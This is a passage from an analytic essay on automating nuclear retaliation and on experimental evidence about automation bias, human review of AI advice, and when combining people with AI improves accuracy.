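The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, is the usual precedent for automated retaliation. Blair described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff, the country's top military body, would activate a radio station by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station then lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would launch themselves and broadcast the order to nuclear missiles during a 30-minute flight. A small team had to perform some mechanical procedures at the station, but everything else was automatic.

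In other accounts of Perimeter, people have a larger role. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers deep in a bunker launching the command rockets. Horowitz notes disputes over whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. He writes that in most accounts, it passes launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff does not respond.

Podvig treats Perimeter as one of several backup channels for a launch order. He cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s for use during a period of threat, but that it had too little support among leaders and never operated. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although outsiders don't know how much freedom that person had. Podvig's account is probably more reliable than Blair's on whether people remained involved, because Blair relied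 on recollections. But the surviving record is thin, as Podvig stresses.

Blair and Podvig agree that the system had two important safeguards. The leadership had to enable it in advance, and it would respond only after nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin's later article mentions only a loss of contact as the trigger. A loss of contact alone would be a far more dangerous trigger because an ordinary communications fault could cause it.

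Perimeter waited for explosions and could retaliate even if Soviet leaders had died, which made it safer for them to wait when a warning was uncertain. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed American system shares Perimeter's nickname, but it could launch before any weapon landed, so it would let the United States act sooner.

Even if Perimeter helped Russia, that would not show that the United States needs a similar system. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Russia automated because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order. US commanders are confident that their people would carry one out, so automation would add substantial risk for little gain.

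### Giving up control to make a threat credible

Supporters of automated retaliation also make an argument that does not depend on speed. Once an attack has destroyed a country, killing millions of people in return will not bring it back, so an attacker might doubt that the victim's leaders would retaliate. A machine that retaliates regardless of how the leaders feel removes that doubt, and may deter the attack if the attacker knows about it.

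Schelling took the idea of giving up control to an extreme by imagining a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel with a known chance of starting total war each day. The owner can't stop it until the enemy meets the owner's demands. Schelling argued that the more automatic the box is, the less the enemy gains by holding out to test the owner's nerve. He wanted the daily chance to be small because the owner runs the same risk. At 1% a day, the chance of war reaches about 26% after 30 days.

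A retaliation machine is supposed to do nothing unless an attack occurs. If it can also misfire, it resembles Schelling's box, because both countries face some risk of war every day it is switched on. A rival may try to end the crisis quickly to escape that risk, but it may also try to disable the machine.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that automation could make threats more credible but concludes that the risks outweigh any bargaining advantage. Nobody could call off the response once the machine had started it, and an enemy or a third party could try to trigger it with false data. Johnson also cites research on revenge suggesting that leaders readily commit to retaliation even when it brings no strategic benefit, so a machine adds little credibility if attackers already expect revenge.

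A commitment also works only if the adversary knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and fails to tell anyone in time. According to Podvig, the real Soviet Union made no attempt to explain its command procedures to the United States, though the automatic mode its officials discussed would have come with a warning to the adversary. Lowther and McGiffin likewise want the president to announce when the American system is in automatic mode.

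The announcement may not be enough, because a rival cannot see from outside how much autonomy a piece of software has. A president who can switch automatic mode on can presumably switch it off, so the rival still has a reason to test the president's nerve. Removing the off switch would make the threat more credible but would also remove the last chance to correct a mistake. Experiments are needed to find out whether automated threats intimidate people in practice.

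### The argument for keeping the delay

Delay gives people time to discover that a warning is false, as Petrov did in 1983. According to Podvig, Soviet procedures deliberately included a delay. After a validated alarm, the leaders could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could decide not to respond, and might have treated a single missile or explosion as an accident.

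This arrangement also eased the human bottleneck. Leaders could take the preliminary step quickly on moderate evidence, because it was not a decision to launch, and save the slow review for the final order. Shortening the whole process would have meant taking the irreversible step on weak evidence.

The Soviet Union could wait because it expected some of its weapons to survive an attack. Podvig cites a document in which the military assumed that only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the model's terms, slow approval did not raise S by much. Horowitz made the same point to Field about the United States, saying that secure second-strike forces can absorb some variation in speed.

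Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. The objection is serious, but launching sooner would save those lives only if the prospect of a faster response deterred the attack, because a launch would not stop missiles already in flight.

Leaders also have their own reasons to keep control. Horowitz points out that they generally avoid limiting their options when a conflict might escalate. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that no senior leader is likely to cede all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. This makes full automation less likely, but a leader who keeps formal control can still approve whatever the machine recommends.

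The argument for delay is weakest if nuclear forces can no longer survive a first strike. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that AI will help sensors find missile submarines, and would not bet on them staying hidden over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who took part in the same interview, thinks this is not close to happening, but that even a 10% increase in the risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Horowitz is more sceptical, because tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors, better batteries and reliable underwater communication, and mobile launchers on land could move before a strike arrived.

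### Delay before a war and delay during one

The effect of delay also depends on which decision is delayed. When a government is considering whether to start a nuclear war, delay leaves time for diplomacy and second thoughts. It does harm mainly if the government believes that an enemy is about to strike, as in the model. When a government is responding to a real attack, it may lose weapons, communications or the people authorised to respond during a delay. McGuire similarly insists that a human make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects much more delegation once a nuclear war has begun.

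This suggests using slow human review for first use and fast machines for retaliation. But leaders who launch in response to a false alarm believe they are retaliating when they are actually starting the war. The distinction is safe to rely on only when the evidence of an attack is very strong, so it matters a lot that Perimeter waited for explosions.

### What deference does to a false alarm

Missile warning has the same problem as the aircraft alarm described earlier, but attacks are far rarer. Suppose that the chance of one in any given hour is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. Then

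chance of attack after an alarm = (0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

An alarm therefore means about a 0.1% chance of attack. The operators would see roughly nine false alarms a year.

Suppose the system uses satellites, and a human reviewer has a separate radar that is just as accurate and makes unrelated errors. If the radar also shows an attack, the chance of a real attack rises to about 50%, and if it shows nothing, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. A reviewer who copies the satellite system's answer leaves the chance at 0.1%. But a president who mistakes the reviewer's answer for independent confirmation will think the chance is about 50%, so the review has made the decision worse.

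Partial deference removes most of the value of a confirmation too. If the reviewer accepts the system's alarms without checking half the time and checks the radar properly the other half, a confirmation raises the chance of attack only from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the reviewer would approve about half of all false alarms. A rejection from this reviewer, however, is as informative as before, since it can only come from a proper check.

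The danger is greater in a crisis. If the chance of attack in a given hour is one in 1,000, the alarm alone raises it to about 50%. A confirmation that only copies the alarm adds no information, but if leaders treat it as independent, the chance of attack will appear to be 99.9%. The model's threshold for a strike is 80%, so the alarm alone would not justify one, but the copied confirmation would make a strike seem justified.

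Lowther and McGiffin point out that the United States already checks infrared satellite data against long-range radar. Their plan to require several algorithms to agree follows the same principle, but the algorithms may share blind spots, like the paired AIs in Catalini and colleagues' model. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train any such system on simulated attacks. If several algorithms learned from the same simulations, they could all misclassify the same unfamiliar event.

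CSIS suggests that AI might err towards caution, because wars are rare and a model that learns from past patterns will rate them as unlikely. That depends on the training data. Developers who simulate attacks must choose how often they occur, and a model trained on frequent attacks may overestimate how likely they are in reality.

### Horowitz on trust and second-strike confidence

Horowitz argues that AI could make crises more dangerous at some times and safer at others, depending on how its perceived reliability compares with its actual reliability. He divides the life of a technology into three periods. He calls the first the automation bias period, when enthusiasm can exceed performance, and considers it the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Officers may trust a warning system too much, or leaders may take risks because they believe AI surveillance has given them an advantage.

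Disappointment then leads to a trust gap, in which the technology is better than people think. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, which probably made their army less effective. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore a good system that could have given them more warning time or exposed a false alarm. With enough experience, people reach a calibrated period, in which their trust roughly matches the machine's reliability and both kinds of mistake become less likely.

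Horowitz does not claim that every technology follows this path. Trust in DVD players, for example, grew steadily as they improved. An early accident can also turn an organisation against a technology for years. Training can reduce overconfidence even in the first period, and slight excess distrust may be useful in missile warning because it protects against automation bias. The worst case is when an armed force is enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults.

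Operators of nuclear warning systems may never reach the calibrated period. They can learn a system's false-alarm rate from peacetime experience, but not how well it detects a real nuclear attack, because they have none to compare it with. Long experience could even make them trust the system too much, if they take years without an obvious failure as proof that it would work in a war.

According to Horowitz, a state's interest in automating its nuclear systems depends mostly on how confident it is in its second-strike forces. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system. He suggests this may be why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers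 could likewise come from its conventional weakness relative to the United States.

The type of government may matter as well. An autocrat who fears that soldiers will disobey may want as few people as possible between the leader and the weapons. Horowitz also considers normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part quickly affects others. If the theory is right, adding AI could be dangerous even with well-trained operators.

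Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test these claims, since states have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems. Second-strike confidence is a plausible deciding factor and fits the first-strike model, but AI can change that confidence. If a rival's sensors appear to threaten a state's submarines, the state may begin to want automated retaliation even if its own AI is no more reliable than before. Its leaders' beliefs about the sensors could matter as much as whether the sensors work.

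AI could also give human reviewers more time to question a warning by recognising a missile launch sooner. Horowitz therefore favours agreements that allow AI in early warning but require human control over launch. He expects the states least confident in their second-strike forces to be the least willing to sign.

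## Laboratory and survey experiments on deference to machine advice

A reviewer's confirmation is worth little if the reviewer only copies the machine. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people do this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

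The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these, while students without it missed 3%. On another six occasions the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

In the totals given in Skitka's NASA report, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. Students with the aid got about 11 more right among the 88 events that it handled properly, and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed. The article's abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, and every error did equal harm, the aid would be worth having as long as it failed in less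 than about a fifth of events.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. An organisation that asks its reviewers what they checked could therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

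### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

In Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey, each of the 9,000 participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

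People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Background combines factual knowledge of AI, exposure to the topic and practical experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too readily, and those who know more have learned its limits.

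These percentages count switches to right and wrong answers alike, so their rise and fall shows a change in reliance but not necessarily in automation bias. A smaller result is better evidence of bias. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The differences in switching are also modest, and AI background predicts very little about who will switch.

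Some of the deference was not specific to machines. When the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, people switched their answers more often for a human than for an AI. They switched more often for the AI only when the adviser was described as still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the trials counted, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

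There were 516 of these trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, about what the design would produce if they included every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. (Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should produce about 524.) The advice was right in about half of these trials, so nobody could have made the error of following wrong advice in them. For the trials where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates are more useful, and the gap between the groups is about as large.

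The denominator is a bigger problem for their measure of algorithm aversion, which is about 45% in both groups. They count a participant as averse for not switching when the AI was right, and the totals suggest that this includes people who had agreed with the AI from the start. The figure is therefore poor evidence for their conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

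Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. Guessing would have scored 50%. The gap in automation bias between the two groups remains after adjusting for practice scores. The adjustment matters because a person who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer.

The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate for both. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, but it couldn't make them more accurate in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other.

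This comparison doesn't establish that military training prevents automation bias. The surveys took place three years apart, and many people gained experience with AI tools in between. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. West Point selects its cadets as well as training them, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. The experiment also covers only commission errors, because participants had no chance to notice something the AI had missed.

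### Effort, suspicion and a false warning of attack

People may also accept a wrong answer because rejecting it means more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and put errors in some. Half the workers only had to mark the wrong figures, while the rest also had to correct them.

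Workers who had to supply a correction caught fewer of the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as an example of the mental shortcuts behind automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. That difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. In the earlier formula for a reviewer's value, the extra work lowered both c, the share of errors caught, and f, the share of correct answers spoiled. The extra work is harmful where a missed error does much more damage than a false correction, as in fraud detection.

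The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of figures that didn't fit the definitions on the screen. They spent about the same time on right and wrong suggestions.

Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, but the design favoured sceptics because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting them all 43%. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which would reduce their accuracy more with a system that is usually right.

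*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, tested deference in a situation like Petrov's. In the first of its two studies, 113 people faced five hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also saw a risk estimate that they believed came from an AI with access to the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

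Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about 11 people and three. The AI had no extra information, but participants had only about four seconds to read each indicator, so relying on its summary was tempting.

Tao points out that the study had no group with a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a person. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and a survey can't reproduce the experience of deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Real leaders might be more careful, or they might defer more because of stress and years of seeing a system work well.

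### Time pressure

The evidence that reviewers rely more on a machine when they have less time is not as consistent as *Offloading Score* (2026) suggests. The paper calls this evidence "robust" and uses it as a benchmark to validate a new measure of reliance.

The clearest support comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants applied logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary alien patients. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw a timer and a recommended time of 60 seconds per patient. When the AI's advice appeared at the start and was second-best or wrong, participants gave the same answer as the AI 41% of the time without a timer and 59% of the time with one.

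An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant increase. Its 159 participants alternated between blocks with and without a timer, and those who had worked under pressure kept working fast after the timer disappeared. This may have hidden the timer's effect. It also suggests that reviewers could keep rushing after a busy period ends.

Deferring more did not make participants much worse at the task. In the second experiment, a timer cut the time that people with AI advice spent on each patient from 76 seconds to 41, but their average score fell only from 77% to 74%. For people without AI, the score fell from 66% to 51%. The AI advice therefore prevented most of the harm of hurrying, even though it was far from reliable.

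Time pressure can help people who have a very reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises earlier work by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better. But in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, two experiments on screening luggage X-rays found no benefit from time pressure, and the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure increased overreliance and reduced accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues report that the average weight the pathology experts described earlier gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time limits.

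People can use a machine more without deferring to it more. When Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions, participants used the automation more under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

Some of the disagreement may come from when the deadline falls. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to revise usually reduced their reliance on the AI, perhaps because hurried people do whatever takes the least effort. That would lead them to accept the machine's answer when they see it first, but to keep their own when they have already given one.

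### Remedies and their cost in time

This explanation suggests making reviewers decide before they see the advice. Swaroop and colleagues tested this. Under time pressure, people who decided first repeated the AI's wrong or second-best answers 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice at the start. Deciding first also took longer, at 55 seconds per patient instead of 41. Without time pressure, the rates were 36% and 41%, and neither this gap nor the three-second difference in time was statistically significant.

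Under time pressure, answering before seeing the machine's advice raised the average score only from 74% to 76%. At these speeds a reviewer would get through about 65 cases an hour instead of 88. For routine work where errors do little harm, the small gain in accuracy doesn't justify the lost speed. The rule looks more useful when an employer applies it selectively. Swaroop and colleagues found that in the group that over-relied more, scores on hard questions rose from 55% to 70% when the advice came after their own answer. A person's overreliance in the first half of the session also predicted it in the second half, so an employer could identify in advance the reviewers who most need to slow down.

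Explanations have a weaker record. They can reduce overreliance when they make the machine's answer easy to check, according to earlier research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). An explanation that only argues for the answer may just persuade people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanation people saw affected how much they relied on an AI but not how accurate they were. Participants who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, measured from when the whole explanation had appeared. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference to overreliance.

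Training takes time once, while deciding first or reading an explanation takes time in every case. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka told some students how people over-rely on automated aids and how to avoid it. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training. Students told only that they must verify every instruction followed 3.3, not significantly fewer than the ordinary-training group. None of the training reduced omission errors. Warning people about bad instructions may make them check each instruction, but it does not prompt them to look for problems when the aid gives no instruction.

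Skitka also tested two precautions, showing the word "Verify" with every instruction and adding a second crew member who shared responsibility for monitoring. Neither reduced either kind of error, and adding a second person doubles the staff time. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with no other task might have helped more.

Letting people see the machine fail seems more promising. In Tao's study, one group saw the AI make an obviously unreasonable prediction in one of the first four crises, which took less than two minutes. Only 9.1% of them launched in the last crisis, about the same as people without an AI. However, the final warning was false for everyone, so Tao could not tell whether the same people would also have ignored a true one, which could be just as serious in missile warning.

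Beck and colleagues found no such benefit. They gave half their workers three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half three right ones, and both groups did equally well afterwards. Tao's participants saw the outcome of each crisis, so they knew that the AI had failed, but Beck and colleagues do not describe giving their workers any feedback during the task. Without feedback, a worker who did not notice the early errors could not learn from them.

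Making people answer for their decisions does not reliably help. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be held accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. The lower error rate among people who already felt accountable, mentioned earlier, may simply mean that they were more careful. Money did not help either. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers and saw no improvement. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but did not rely on it more appropriately.

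Reviewers would need only a moment to read the machine's error rate. The evidence that showing it would help is indirect, because Horowitz and Kahn described how much testing an adviser had undergone instead of giving a percentage. The cadets' response suggests that some people would use such information. But Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it made mistakes and overestimated how many. Reviewers cannot identify the wrong answers from an average error rate, so a separate estimate for each case would be more useful, provided that the machine is less confident when it is wrong.

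### Experts, real stakes and rare errors

Experiments with students and online workers may exaggerate how much professionals defer to machine advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, it was much weaker. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the judgments they made, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

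Expertise only partly protects people from deferring to wrong advice, as the pilots with the false engine fire showed. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors gave the wrong answer in 66% of the cases where an AI label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online workers. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathology experts, those with more experience relied less on the AI. Clinical trials give better evidence on expert performance because they can compare doctors with and without AI on the kind of cases they see at work.

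High stakes are harder to study. Beck and colleagues' experiment offered a bonus of less than a pound, so it can't show how people would behave if a mistake might kill someone or end a career. They might check the machine's advice more carefully, or they might follow it because a mistake is easier to defend when the machine made it too.

Rare errors are the hardest to study because few experiments can last long enough for one to occur. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent about 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that pace, somebody checking a machine that errs once in 10,000 cases would work for 133 hours on average before meeting an error. Researchers therefore make errors common. The advice was wrong in more than half of the cases that counted in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and in about half of Horowitz and Kahn's. Even Skitka's "highly reliable" aid failed in 12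 events out of 100. Making errors this common removes the long uneventful periods in which, according to Bainbridge, people lose the attention and skill they need to catch them.

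## Trials that compare people, AI and the two together

Experiments on deference measure how often people follow a wrong answer. An employer deciding whether to keep a reviewer also needs to know how well the machine performs without one. A reviewer's accuracy might rise from 70% to 80% with the machine's help, but if the machine alone scores 85%, keeping the reviewer lowers accuracy. Finding this out requires a trial with three arms: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

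*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 comparisons of people, AI and the two together from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

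Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, so the findings are directly relevant to human review.

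Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a synthesis limited to generative AI, for which AI agents found and read the papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the two working alone. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. It is also measured against a benchmark that is slightly too high, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Even so, the two syntheses agree, and they share almost no studies. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies and something else may be the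 cause.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain mathematically why combining people and AI often disappoints. They cite a proof that a pair generally can't beat its better member if the rule for combining their answers depends only on how accurate each is overall. To do better, the reviewer has to know something about the particular case. In seven clinical studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less willing to correct it.

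### Which cases to give to a person

Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to decide case by case. Suppose an AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true, and that its estimates are calibrated, so that 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 are true. They define V(x) as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. Without a person, the best policy is to call the statement true if x is above 0.5 and false otherwise, which gives the right answer with probability max(x, 1 − x). Automation therefore wins wherever

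V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would be right at least as often as the AI, because they could simply copy it, but participants sometimes did worse. When they saw an estimate of 0.81, they were right about 78% of the time, compared with 81% if they had followed the AI. When they saw 0.57, they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the AI.

V(x) already includes the effects of people's biases, their effort and any information they have that the AI lacks. An employer can estimate V(x) from records of people who saw the AI's estimates, then use it to predict the accuracy of untried designs. This works only if accuracy depends on the probability people see, not on its wording or how the AI produced it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this assumption by predicting the results of designs before running them.

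In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 factual statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win $20. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but the two were right on different statements. People were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, and less accurate outside that range. At 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time.

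The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and give people the rest along with the AI's estimates. That September, 2,000 new participants tried this design and four others:

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
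| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that took no human time because the AI decided them.

Selective automation was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so people did add something. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than having people see every estimate and make every decision, and it took less than half the labour. For an organisation with a queue of cases, the labour saved may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

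Showing people the AI's estimates on the remaining cases raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The AI had already decided the cases it could predict with most confidence, and an estimate near 0.5 gives a person little information. Its advice helped only when people decided every case, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Three coarse ratings, similar to a traffic light, worked as well as exact probabilities.

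The largest error in the predictions was 1.6 points, for people working without AI. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too.

### Overconfidence and effort

Participants gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They may have underrated the AI or overrated their own information. Their answers suggest the latter, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

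Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the AI and to their own information, on a scale where 1 is the correct weight for independent information. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information 1.6. Correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their underweighting of the AI.

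Professional radiologists had the opposite problem in a 2023 study by Agarwal and others. They gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.87, so they discounted good advice without being overconfident. For some cases, hiding the AI's estimate improved their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outsiders, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, training needs to give radiologists evidence that the AI works and show amateur fact-checkers how often they themselves are wrong. Individual results also vary widely around the average. Axis Imaging News reports an analysis led by Harvard Medical School in which AI made some radiologists' readings less accurate.

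The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5. But averaged over all statements, showing the estimates reduced effort by only about a tenth and did little harm to the quality of people's own information. Making the AI's estimates vaguer to keep people working can help in Athey and colleagues' theory, but it would have been a mistake here.

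It might have helped in an experiment with recruiters that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in 2022. According to Agarwal and colleagues, recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort when the AI's assessments were more precise, and their decisions were more accurate overall with the less precise AI. That drop in effort was about four times the average drop among the fact-checkers.

### The same people with a better AI

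GPT-4o was old by 2026, so Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, using 5,000 of the statements and the V(x) they had already measured. The AI alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best mix of automation and human judgment would reach 86.7%. If people saw every AI estimate and made every decision, accuracy would be 83.0%, so requiring a human decision in each case would lower accuracy by 3.4 points compared with the AI alone.

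In the best mix, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Most of these lie near the edge of the band, where a person and the AI are about equally accurate, so it hardly matters who decides them.

Even the tiny gain from human judgment may be an overestimate. The participants had their advantage on statements that were difficult for an AI without internet access, and they could look those statements up. Statements that are still difficult for Sol after a web search are probably difficult for a person with a search engine too. The accuracy figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a check of 20 of Sol's apparent errors found 12 in which the statement was ambiguous or the database had the wrong answer.

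### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has the most trials with qualified professionals. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and left others with their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors who took part, the median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The same review also reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

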